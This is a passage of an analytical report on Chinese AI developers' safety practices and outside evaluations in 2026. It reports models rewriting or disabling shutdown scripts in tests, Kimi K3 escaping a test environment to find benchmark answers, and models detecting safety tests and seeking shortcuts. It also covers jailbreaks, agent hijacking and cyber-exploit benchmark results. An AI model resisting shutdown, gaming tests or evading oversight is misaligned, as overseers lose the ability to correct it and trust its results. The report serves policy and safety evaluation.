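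The reply is strongest against some of the index's broader criteria. In 2026 the institute urged companies to strengthen whistleblower protections, reverse their retreat from pledges to pause, and align their lobbying with their leaders' statements on safety. These recommendations address problems at American companies, where employees sue, leak and resign in public. A company's low mark on such criteria may reflect its country more than its models.

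It works much less well against the finding that Chinese developers rarely publish test results. Seven of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count had themselves promised both testing and disclosure in China's own industry commitments. One can set aside everything written in London or San Francisco and still ask whether they did so. (The promise dates from December 2024, so it can't count against the releases of the preceding four years.)

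A bias toward Western habits also wouldn't explain why some Western developers score low. If the index simply rewarded those habits, xAI and Mistral should score higher than Z.ai and Alibaba, but they don't.

People outside China also bear the risk. Many of these models have open weights, so people in Lagos or São Paulo can run them without any contact with the Chinese regulator. If a developer has told only its own government what its model can do, those users and their governments have to find out for themselves.

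The best evidence against the reply, though, is that in autumn 2026 several large Chinese developers began adopting the safety practices that Western evaluators look for.

### Tencent's system card

SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September, before the most interesting disclosures. In a 1 December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote that leading Chinese companies had become more serious about safety within a few weeks. Some of her examples concern restraint, such as Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3's weights in stages. Others concern testing and disclosure, and Tencent's is the most substantial of these.

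Tencent launched Hy4, a large model that works with text, images and video, on 4 November. In its announcement, Tencent (2026) said it would release the weights and a system card in the coming days, with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. Both appeared on 20 November. The card describes how Tencent evaluated the model's safety, the results, and the known risks, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a Chinese news report. It is 81 pages long and includes evaluations of severe risks by independent third parties. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such a card.

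The card came out 16 days after the product launch but no later than the weights, so whether it counts as a result "at or before launch" depends on which date is used. For open weights, the date of their release matters most, because until then Tencent could still have decided to withhold them. The gap also made this close to a staged release, with Tencent's own service first and the irreversible step later, although 16 days is a short time in which to act on a bad result.

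Tencent's safeguards include limits on training data. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reported that the company limited the cybersecurity data it used, to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, and described the data it did use as defensive security data. This approach suits open-weight models because someone with a copy can train away the refusals and use the dangerous knowledge that remains, but has to supply any material the model never learned.

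Along with the standard version, Tencent released a compressed version and the base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers normally teach refusals during that training. A test showing that the standard version refuses requests for malware would therefore reveal little about the base model, whereas limits on the training data apply to both.

Tencent has no known safety framework, so readers of Hy4's card can learn how the model performed but not what results would have led Tencent to withhold the weights. In the safety section of its launch announcement, Tencent emphasised cyber and biological misuse. Under scientific research, it advertised that Hy4 was "advancing into the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning the use of a model to help develop better models, and that Hy4 had already improved the systems Tencent uses to train smaller ones. Researchers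 who worry about loss of control regard this ability as one of the main things to test for.

The name of Tencent's card is a small clue to where the company got the idea. The Chinese report prints "System Card" in English, the term OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google and xAI publish "model cards", an older name that is also common among open-weight developers. Tencent could easily have used "model card", so its choice suggests that its staff had OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents in mind. The name doesn't show why they wanted a card.

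### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

DeepSeek, which scored lowest of the three Chinese companies in the index, instead paid an outsider to test its model. Its earlier disclosures were uneven. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes a fairly candid passage on training data. In it, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it collected for its V3 model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such material on purpose in the last phase of initial training. The passage responds to a complaint from American competitors about copying and has little to do with severe risk.

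Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) deals directly with severe risk. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance, regardless of the outcome, and did not review, revise or veto the findings.

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The result that drew the most attention came from a shutdown test, in which an AI agent works on a computer where a script is due to switch it off, and the testers check whether it leaves the script alone. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that the model rewrote the script in 40 percent of the relevant cases when the testers had added no guardrails. The researchers stressed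 that they had seen this in scripted tests, not in live use.

More reassuringly, Concordia AI found that the model had only a "limited capacity" to replicate itself or deceive its makers, according to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. The August version was also substantially safer than the one DeepSeek had released in April. But Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) noted that users can get around the safeguards, and Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) singled out cybersecurity among the remaining risks of misuse.

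DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's test and gave it good terms, better than many auditors get. But Concordia AI also sells advice and may want to be hired again, which could bias its findings. One check is to compare them with those of Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University and which received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. A month earlier, Fangcun AI had published tests of a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), that model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent.

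The models and tests were different, so the closeness of the 40 and 39 percent results is partly coincidence. Even so, both groups found improvement on earlier versions and a serious weakness related to shutdown. The evaluation that DeepSeek paid for was no more favorable than the other.

When Fangcun AI's researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the figure fell from 39 percent to 2 percent. The behaviour therefore looks more like overeagerness to finish the task than an attempt to survive. The researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". This is still a problem because people who deploy agents will not always remember to add the instruction. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the rate in normal use could be higher or lower.

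The most important limitation of Concordia AI's work is its timing. DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 as an open-weight model on 13 August, and the assessment came out fifteen weeks later, in late November, after DeepSeek had also released V4.1 Flash. The findings could not have affected the decision to publish V4 Pro's weights. The testing was also "black-box", meaning the testers saw how the model responded to their inputs but did not examine its internal workings. DeepSeek has reached the highest level of adoption without publishing a framework.

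V4 Pro 0813 falls within the period of the SemiAnalysis count, so the assessment would at most raise the number of releases with a result from 31 to 32, and the share from 3.6 to 3.7 percent. The number with a result at launch would stay at nine. The count is therefore a poor way to follow change at the top of the industry, because it barely changes when one of China's best-known developers submits its flagship to an outside test for loss of control.

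The European Union's list of systemic risks probably shaped the design of the assessment. The EU uses the term "systemic risk" in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Concordia AI's five areas are the same, except that they leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, and they include the exact phrases "cyber offence" and "harmful manipulation". The Shanghai framework, which Concordia AI helped to write a year earlier, divides the subject differently and has separate headings for self-replication and for collusion between agents. DeepSeek may have wanted the assessment in order to satisfy European regulators or customers, but the overlap in wording isn't enough to establish that.

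### ByteDance's safety unit

In the autumn of 2026 Seed, the ByteDance division that builds the Doubao models, set up a unit for alignment (making models act as their developers intend) and preparedness. OpenAI adopted the term "preparedness" in 2023 for its work on severe risks. The name is not an obvious choice, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic use other terms, so ByteDance most likely took it from OpenAI, as with Tencent's card.

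The unit also fits ByteDance's domestic promise, made through its cloud company, to put a specialist team in charge of AI safety. A unit inside Seed is better placed than one in the cloud business because its staff work beside the people who train the models and could, in principle, object before a release.

Outsiders would most like to know whether they have the power to do so. ByteDance has no known framework, so its new unit has no public rule to apply. A new department is also the easiest of the three changes to make for show, because it reveals no results that could embarrass the company.

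Outsiders depend more on ByteDance than on DeepSeek to publish test results, because ByteDance keeps its leading models closed. Fangcun AI could test a DeepSeek model without asking permission, and anyone who doubts its figures can download the weights and repeat the tests. Outsiders can send questions to ByteDance's leading models through the company's service, but they can't study a version without the service's filters unless ByteDance provides one. The new unit's own tests may therefore be the only ones that show what those models can do without the filters.

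## Do Chinese developers delay or limit models they judge dangerous?

Testing reduces risk only if a bad result can change what a developer releases. In the second half of 2026, three Chinese developers changed a release because of the model's hacking abilities. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for eleven days, Moonshot removed security-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent limited such material in training Hy4. Alibaba kept its strongest model closed, though probably for other reasons. None of the four has a known safety framework, so each decided case by case, without a published threshold.

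### The GLM-5.3 release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model for coding and long computer tasks, built by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected".

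The surprise can only have been partial, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. What the company had not planned, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, was how much better the model became at turning flaws into working attacks. The scores on Z.ai's card show the difference:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
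|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, longer time limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the American models at finding flaws, which is useful to defenders and attackers alike. At building attacks it was still well behind them, but it had more than doubled its predecessor's score on one test and more than tripled it on the other. (Z.ai's footnotes list only Chinese models among those it ran on ExploitGym, so the American figures in that row are only roughly comparable.)

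Z.ai tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security groups, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). The tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. This useful work shows that the model is powerful, but not whether it would refuse to help a criminal or how easily a criminal could get round a refusal.

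Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 while Z.ai withheld the weights. Axios described a tiered programme open only to selected security partners, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported a limited release to trusted partners. But DeepLearning.AI's newsletter listed the model as available through Z.ai's ordinary subscriptions, which started at $18 a month, and its paid API. If the newsletter is right, the delay applied only to downloading the model, not to using it, for at least part of that period.

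Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, under a new licence. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, explains that the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion a year, must first pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. This would cover the largest cloud companies, which already have staff looking for abuse, but not a small host that doesn't vet its customers or a gang running the model on rented machines.

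It is hard to say what the eleven days changed in the model. The card has sixteen rows of benchmarks, all measuring capability, and no results for safeguards. The CyberGym score is the same one Z.ai gave on 14 August, so either the hardening did not change the model's hacking ability or Z.ai did not measure it again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, later concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

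Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash without a waiting period. Users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, had been trying it under the name Ox Alpha. Z.ai released the weights under the plain MIT licence on the day it revealed the model's identity, apparently while still holding back the larger model. Flash has 321 billion parameters, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, against 94,403 for the full model. If Z.ai thought the GLM-5.3 recipe was dangerous, it had reason to hold back both models, unless it had tested Flash and found it much weaker at hacking.

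American companies have handled similar models differently. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in the spring of 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI prepared a broad release of its Astra model in September but reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a limited group of testers. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. These restrictions have no fixed end date, and the companies can cut off users who abuse the models. Z.ai's partner programme looked similar for eleven days, but then the weights became available to anyone.

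Eleven days is also short compared with the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a vendor to fix a software flaw before they publish it. Z.ai may have reported its findings well before the announcement, in which case defenders had longer, but anyone who first heard of the model's abilities on 14 August had only eleven days to prepare.

### Why open weights change the problem

If someone asks a model running on its developer's own service for a working attack on a hospital's file server, the model may refuse, or a separate filter may block the request. Staff may also notice a pattern in the account's activity and close the account. If the attacker finds a trick that works, the developer can fix the weakness for every user the next day.

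Once an attacker has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer filter its use, suspend the attacker's account or fix that copy. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the attacker can remove with further training. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model.

A developer of open weights therefore has three measures that an attacker can't simply switch off: delaying the release, making the model less capable, or withholding the weights. Delay protects people only if they use the time to prepare. Making the model less capable gives longer protection, though a skilled group with the right data and enough computing power can train some of the ability back in. Only withholding the weights keeps all the other safeguards working, as long as nobody steals the weights.

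How often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests in testing is a poor guide to its risk, because people who want to misuse it will remove the refusals. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model.

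The best argument for open weights is that defenders can use them too. When Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, investigated a recent break-in, the American models' guardrails blocked the work, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. He concedes that attackers can make open models more useful to themselves than closed ones by removing the safety training and adding their own training. A wave of critical vulnerabilities in October made his optimism harder to share. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise.

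Restricting a closed model also only delays misuse if an open model soon catches up. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute calls the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 roughly fits that estimate, since Anthropic's head start for defenders lasted from spring until late August. The American practice gives defenders more time than Z.ai's did, but each new open-weight release can end that head start for everybody.

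### Weakening the model: Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they were out by 5 November. Like GLM-5.3, K3.1 Pro was made by giving an existing model, in this case Kimi K3, much more training. Like Z.ai, Moonshot found that its model got better at hacking as that training went on.

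Moonshot then identified two sources of the problem, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Some of the general mid-training data contained security material, and some of the later reinforcement learning tasks were security tasks. The company removed both, kept the general coding work, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

The comparison used an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version on 81.0 percent and the older K3 on 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

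By these numbers, the filtering had a fairly small effect. The extra training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score without filtering, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Maier fairly calls the cut more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. But the unfiltered version solves nine in ten of the test's tasks, which leaves little room for higher scores, so the drop in score may understate the loss of ability. The share of tasks the model failed doubled with filtering, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

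The cut looks more sensible when compared with what attackers could already download. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 percent. Filtering kept the released Kimi from beating that score. If the test is a good guide, an attacker who already had DeepSeek's model gained little from Moonshot's.

This is close to Moonshot's stated aim, which is not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The company adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Of these four cases, Moonshot's aim comes closest to a capability threshold, but the limit is relative to other models. If the best closed model can take over a hospital network next year, Moonshot could publish one that is nearly as good and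 still meet its aim. METR's 2023 proposal included a similar allowance, but under it the company would be expected to warn its government.

Outsiders can test the weights Moonshot released, but they can't confirm the size of the reduction it claims, because only Moonshot has the version needed for comparison. The numbers also describe the model at release, before anyone had tried to train the missing skills back in.

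Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, using only security data that it described as defensive. Defensive and offensive data overlap, however, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Moonshot's result is another reason to expect only modest gains from limiting data. Moonshot removed security material at two separate stages, but Kimi could still complete four attacks in five, presumably because a model that understands software deeply can work out much of how to break it. Limits on data may work better in biology, where Chang reported that Tencent also wanted to prevent misuse, because general coding skill doesn't teach a model how to grow a virus.

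Moonshot and Tencent give all users of their open weights the same filtered model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep the stronger ability and choose who gets it. A hospital's security team can register with the American companies and receive a better tool than a stranger can, but with filtered open weights both get the same weaker model. The advantage of filtering is that nobody has to vet users and a stranger gains nothing by using a false identity.

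### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba used to release the weights of its flagship Qwen models. In 2026 it kept Qwen-3.7 closed, and as of July it was the only Chinese company to have stopped opening its flagship, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. On 19 July it promised to open the next model, Qwen-3.8. By December, Thorbecke noted, Alibaba had announced new guardrails for its latest flagship while keeping the more powerful version closed.

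This is the strongest of the four as a safety measure, because a hosted service can keep all its safeguards in place. There is little sign that Alibaba chose it for that reason. A company worried about hacking would probably name the ability that worried it, publish a test, or restrict the model to vetted users, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Alibaba isn't known to have cited a dangerous capability as its reason. Closing the weights also doesn't by itself limit who can use the model, since a company can sell access to anyone who pays.

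Revenue explains Alibaba's decision to close Qwen-3.7 better than danger does. The Strategist cites the publication ChinaTalk, which concluded in April that Chinese developers could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away. In May, technicians at Moonshot said the company's research team wanted open models while its marketing team wanted the income from closed ones. Alibaba's July promise of an open successor also has a political explanation, because it came days after Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. If Alibaba had closed Qwen-3.7 because it was dangerous, it would have been odd to promise an open and presumably stronger model so soon after a speech.

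### Concern, orders, publicity or money?

Chinese officials did take an interest in such releases. In July Reuters reported closed-door meetings between the government and AI developers about restricting foreign access to frontier models, and in October Beijing proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The October draft came about a week before Moonshot's announcement, too late to have caused the filtering, because Moonshot had to remove the data before training the model. The July meetings could more plausibly have influenced it. But if officials had ordered companies to hold back dangerous models, Z.ai probably would not have released GLM-5.3 worldwide after eleven days. DeepSeek also published the weights of V4 Pro on 13 August, the day before Z.ai announced its delay, with no known delay of its own. Officials may have encouraged caution in private, but the companies did not act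 as if they were all following the same order.

Z.ai may have delayed the weights partly for commercial reasons. Until a developer publishes its weights, rival hosts can't undercut its service, so a short delay after launch helps the business even if the model is harmless. Moonshot published weights about twelve days after launch, and Tencent sixteen. The $10 billion clause in GLM-5.3's licence also suits a company that doesn't want cloud giants selling its model without permission. But commercial motives don't explain why Z.ai warned about hacking, since it could have had the same benefits without the warning.

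A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release immediately is also advertising how capable it is. On the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 来了*, from the Chinese outlet Leiphone, described it as the strongest security, coding and open model. Later testing gave these claims some support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The headlines alone don't establish Z.ai's motive, because a model can be both dangerous and well advertised.

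The end date is more revealing, because Z.ai announced the length of the delay on the first day, before it had finished testing, and then published early. Under a safety framework, the release would have depended on the test results. A developer that names the date in advance has more or less decided to release the model regardless, although Z.ai could still have extended the delay if the tests had gone very badly. The partner programme and the scanning Z.ai offered to open-source projects suggest some real concern for defenders, but publicity looks like the larger reason for the delay.

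The evidence of genuine concern is stronger for Moonshot. It published figures showing how little the filtering achieved, and it gave up some of an ability that Z.ai was advertising. A company that wanted only the credit could have announced the filtering without measuring it. Moonshot did also have reasons to want to look responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

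Tencent's motive is harder to judge. It did not promote Hy4 as a hacking model, and limiting the training data brings in no revenue, so neither publicity for the model's strength nor money explains the limits well. Its Xuanwu Lab had helped test GLM-5.3 in August, so some people at the company had seen what such a model could do, though they may have had no say in how Tencent trained Hy4. Tencent may also have wanted to look careful, and the limits would have lost it little business if few customers wanted a model for security work.

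## How do Chinese models' safeguards perform in outside tests?

Most Chinese developers publish little about their safety work, so outside tests are often the best evidence of whether that work changed their models. American and British government institutes and several Chinese groups have tested Chinese models. On the whole, they find that these models are less capable of causing harm than the best American ones but more likely to help with harmful requests, although their safeguards against misuse are improving.

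Dangerous-capability evaluations measure only what a model is able to do, while safeguard tests measure how often the model refuses harmful requests or a filter around it blocks them. Safeguard tests are better evidence of a developer's safety work, because a low score on a hacking evaluation may only mean that the model lacks skill.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The most prominent government test of a Chinese model is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights.

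The institutes first used ExploitBench, the test of building cyberattacks on which Z.ai later reported scores for GLM-5.3. Each of its 41 tasks uses a recent flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and a model earns credit for every stage of an attack it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

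The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, Kimi K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven.

With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If it is about 10 percent, an attacker who could start afresh after each failure would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its builders deliberately included. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small,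 poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it access to the network and told it to attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. The joint test doesn't show how much more often an American model would have refused, because the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full ability. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then released the weights. Moonshot later filtered K3.1 Pro's training data, which would be a sensible response to the institutes' finding, but nothing shows that the finding prompted it.

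For now, Chinese models' weaker abilities limit the harm that weak safeguards can do, and give defenders what AISI calls preparation time. But the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models shrank in 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). If the gap keeps shrinking, developers of open-weight models will have less reason to assume their models are too weak to be dangerous.

### Refusals, from DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

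CAISI's earlier tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, published in September 2025, included a direct comparison of safeguards. CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, a May 2025 update of R1, answered 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

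CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. For example, an agent sorting a person's email might find a message with instructions to send the attacker that person's passwords. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models.

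Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a more mixed result for another Chinese developer. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, and it withstood automated attacks longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve working on an attack at length. The model would probably refuse to tell someone how to break into a hospital's network, but help someone who gives it a flaw and tells it to build the attack. Z.ai may have trained the model to recognise malicious wording but paid less attention to long tasks in which nobody states a bad purpose. Or it may have deliberately allowed these tasks, because security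 professionals build exploits too.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in greater detail. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters. It warned that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is realistic for assessing misuse, since an attacker can also download GLM-5.2 and leave out the filters. It is a less fair comparison of how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because CAISI didn't switch off the American filters as well.

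### Results from Chinese testers

Concordia AI, which later tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro for a fee, also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that covers models from 15 leading Chinese and Western developers. The platform tracks cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score from tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, and a safety score from tests of, for example, how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a risk index. A capable model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can therefore have a lower risk index than a less capable model that refuses few.

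In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index on the platform rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than other models but about as safe. Safeguards in biology were especially poor. On one set of harmful questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the time, and 35 percent refused less than one-fifth.

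These results varied within countries as well as between them. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices throughout. The indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell in every area except loss of control. Tencent's models became much riskier in biology, and models from the American company xAI became much riskier in loss of control.

In its first-quarter report, published in May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. Developers can write thousands of harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, but examples that teach a model not to mislead users when nobody is checking are much harder to write. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control. In 2025, only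 four models scored above 80 out of 100 on its honesty test, and 30 percent scored below 50.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the finding in May, because an index can rise even as refusals improve if dangerous abilities grow faster. Changes to the tests in the new version may also explain part of the increase.

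Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote China's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, has published two risk analyses. The first, from 2025, tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The models posed some real risk of helping with chemical and biological weapons, and showed early signs of being able to deceive people, copy themselves and do AI research. The main difference in the newsletter's summary is that reasoning models were more capable and less safe than the others, and the summary mentions no gap between Chinese and Western models. The second analysis, the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also proposes ways to reduce the risks from people who attack a model and from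 models that escape control.

The most detailed Chinese evidence on safeguards under attack comes from Concordia AI's assessment of the August version of V4 Pro. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails, the extra protections a company can add when it runs a model on its own service, raised the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, the model rewrote a shutdown script in 12 percent of relevant cases, down from 40 percent.

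With its guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models that Concordia AI tested, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. Testers could therefore accurately report very different results for the same model, depending on whether they used a guarded service or downloaded the weights.

### How the comparison changes the gap

The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on which American models a tester chooses. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 44 points below the average of the top American models. But two weeks before the joint test, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores for three somewhat older American models: 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 was only about six points behind Opus 4.8.

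The two rounds of testing were not identical. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's round and 24 percent in the joint one, so the true gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8, which the public could already use, may be a few points wider. It would still be far smaller than the 44 points by which Moonshot trailed the frontier.

Even the smaller gap may overstate the American models' advantage for an attacker, because CAISI measured their scores with system-level safeguards switched off, and the public can only use Opus 4.8 with them on. Someone with an ordinary account could therefore get more help from Kimi K3, which doesn't refuse, than from a slightly more capable model that does.

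CAISI's American comparison models also came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, these were the only companies whose models consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks on Concordia AI's platform. The apparent gap between China and the United States is therefore partly a gap between these two companies and all other developers. Comparing GLM-5.2 with xAI's or Meta's models might have shown a much smaller gap.

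The language of a test can matter just as much. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party talking points it was tested on in Chinese, but 7 percent in English. This test covered political content rather than severe risk, but it shows that a model's trained behaviour can differ greatly between languages. A developer or tester who checks refusals in only one language could therefore miss a serious weakness in another.

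### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the research group Neo Research had found this ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

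If American models began recognising tests before Chinese models did, and behaved better when they recognised one, that may explain some of their advantage in 2025. Later Chinese models could also look safer than their predecessors because they have become better at recognising tests, even if their behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Concordia AI checked its logs for signs of this and often found them, especially in two well-known tests of whether a model will resist shutdown or act against its operators. It advised caution in interpreting those results. The problem is probably smaller for V4 Pro's hacking results, because knowing it is in a test doesn't enable a model to build an exploit beyond its ability, though the model could hide an ability it has. Concordia AI also noticed that V4 Pro tended to look for shortcuts, such as searching for the answers or exploiting flaws in the test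 environment, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

### The testers' interests

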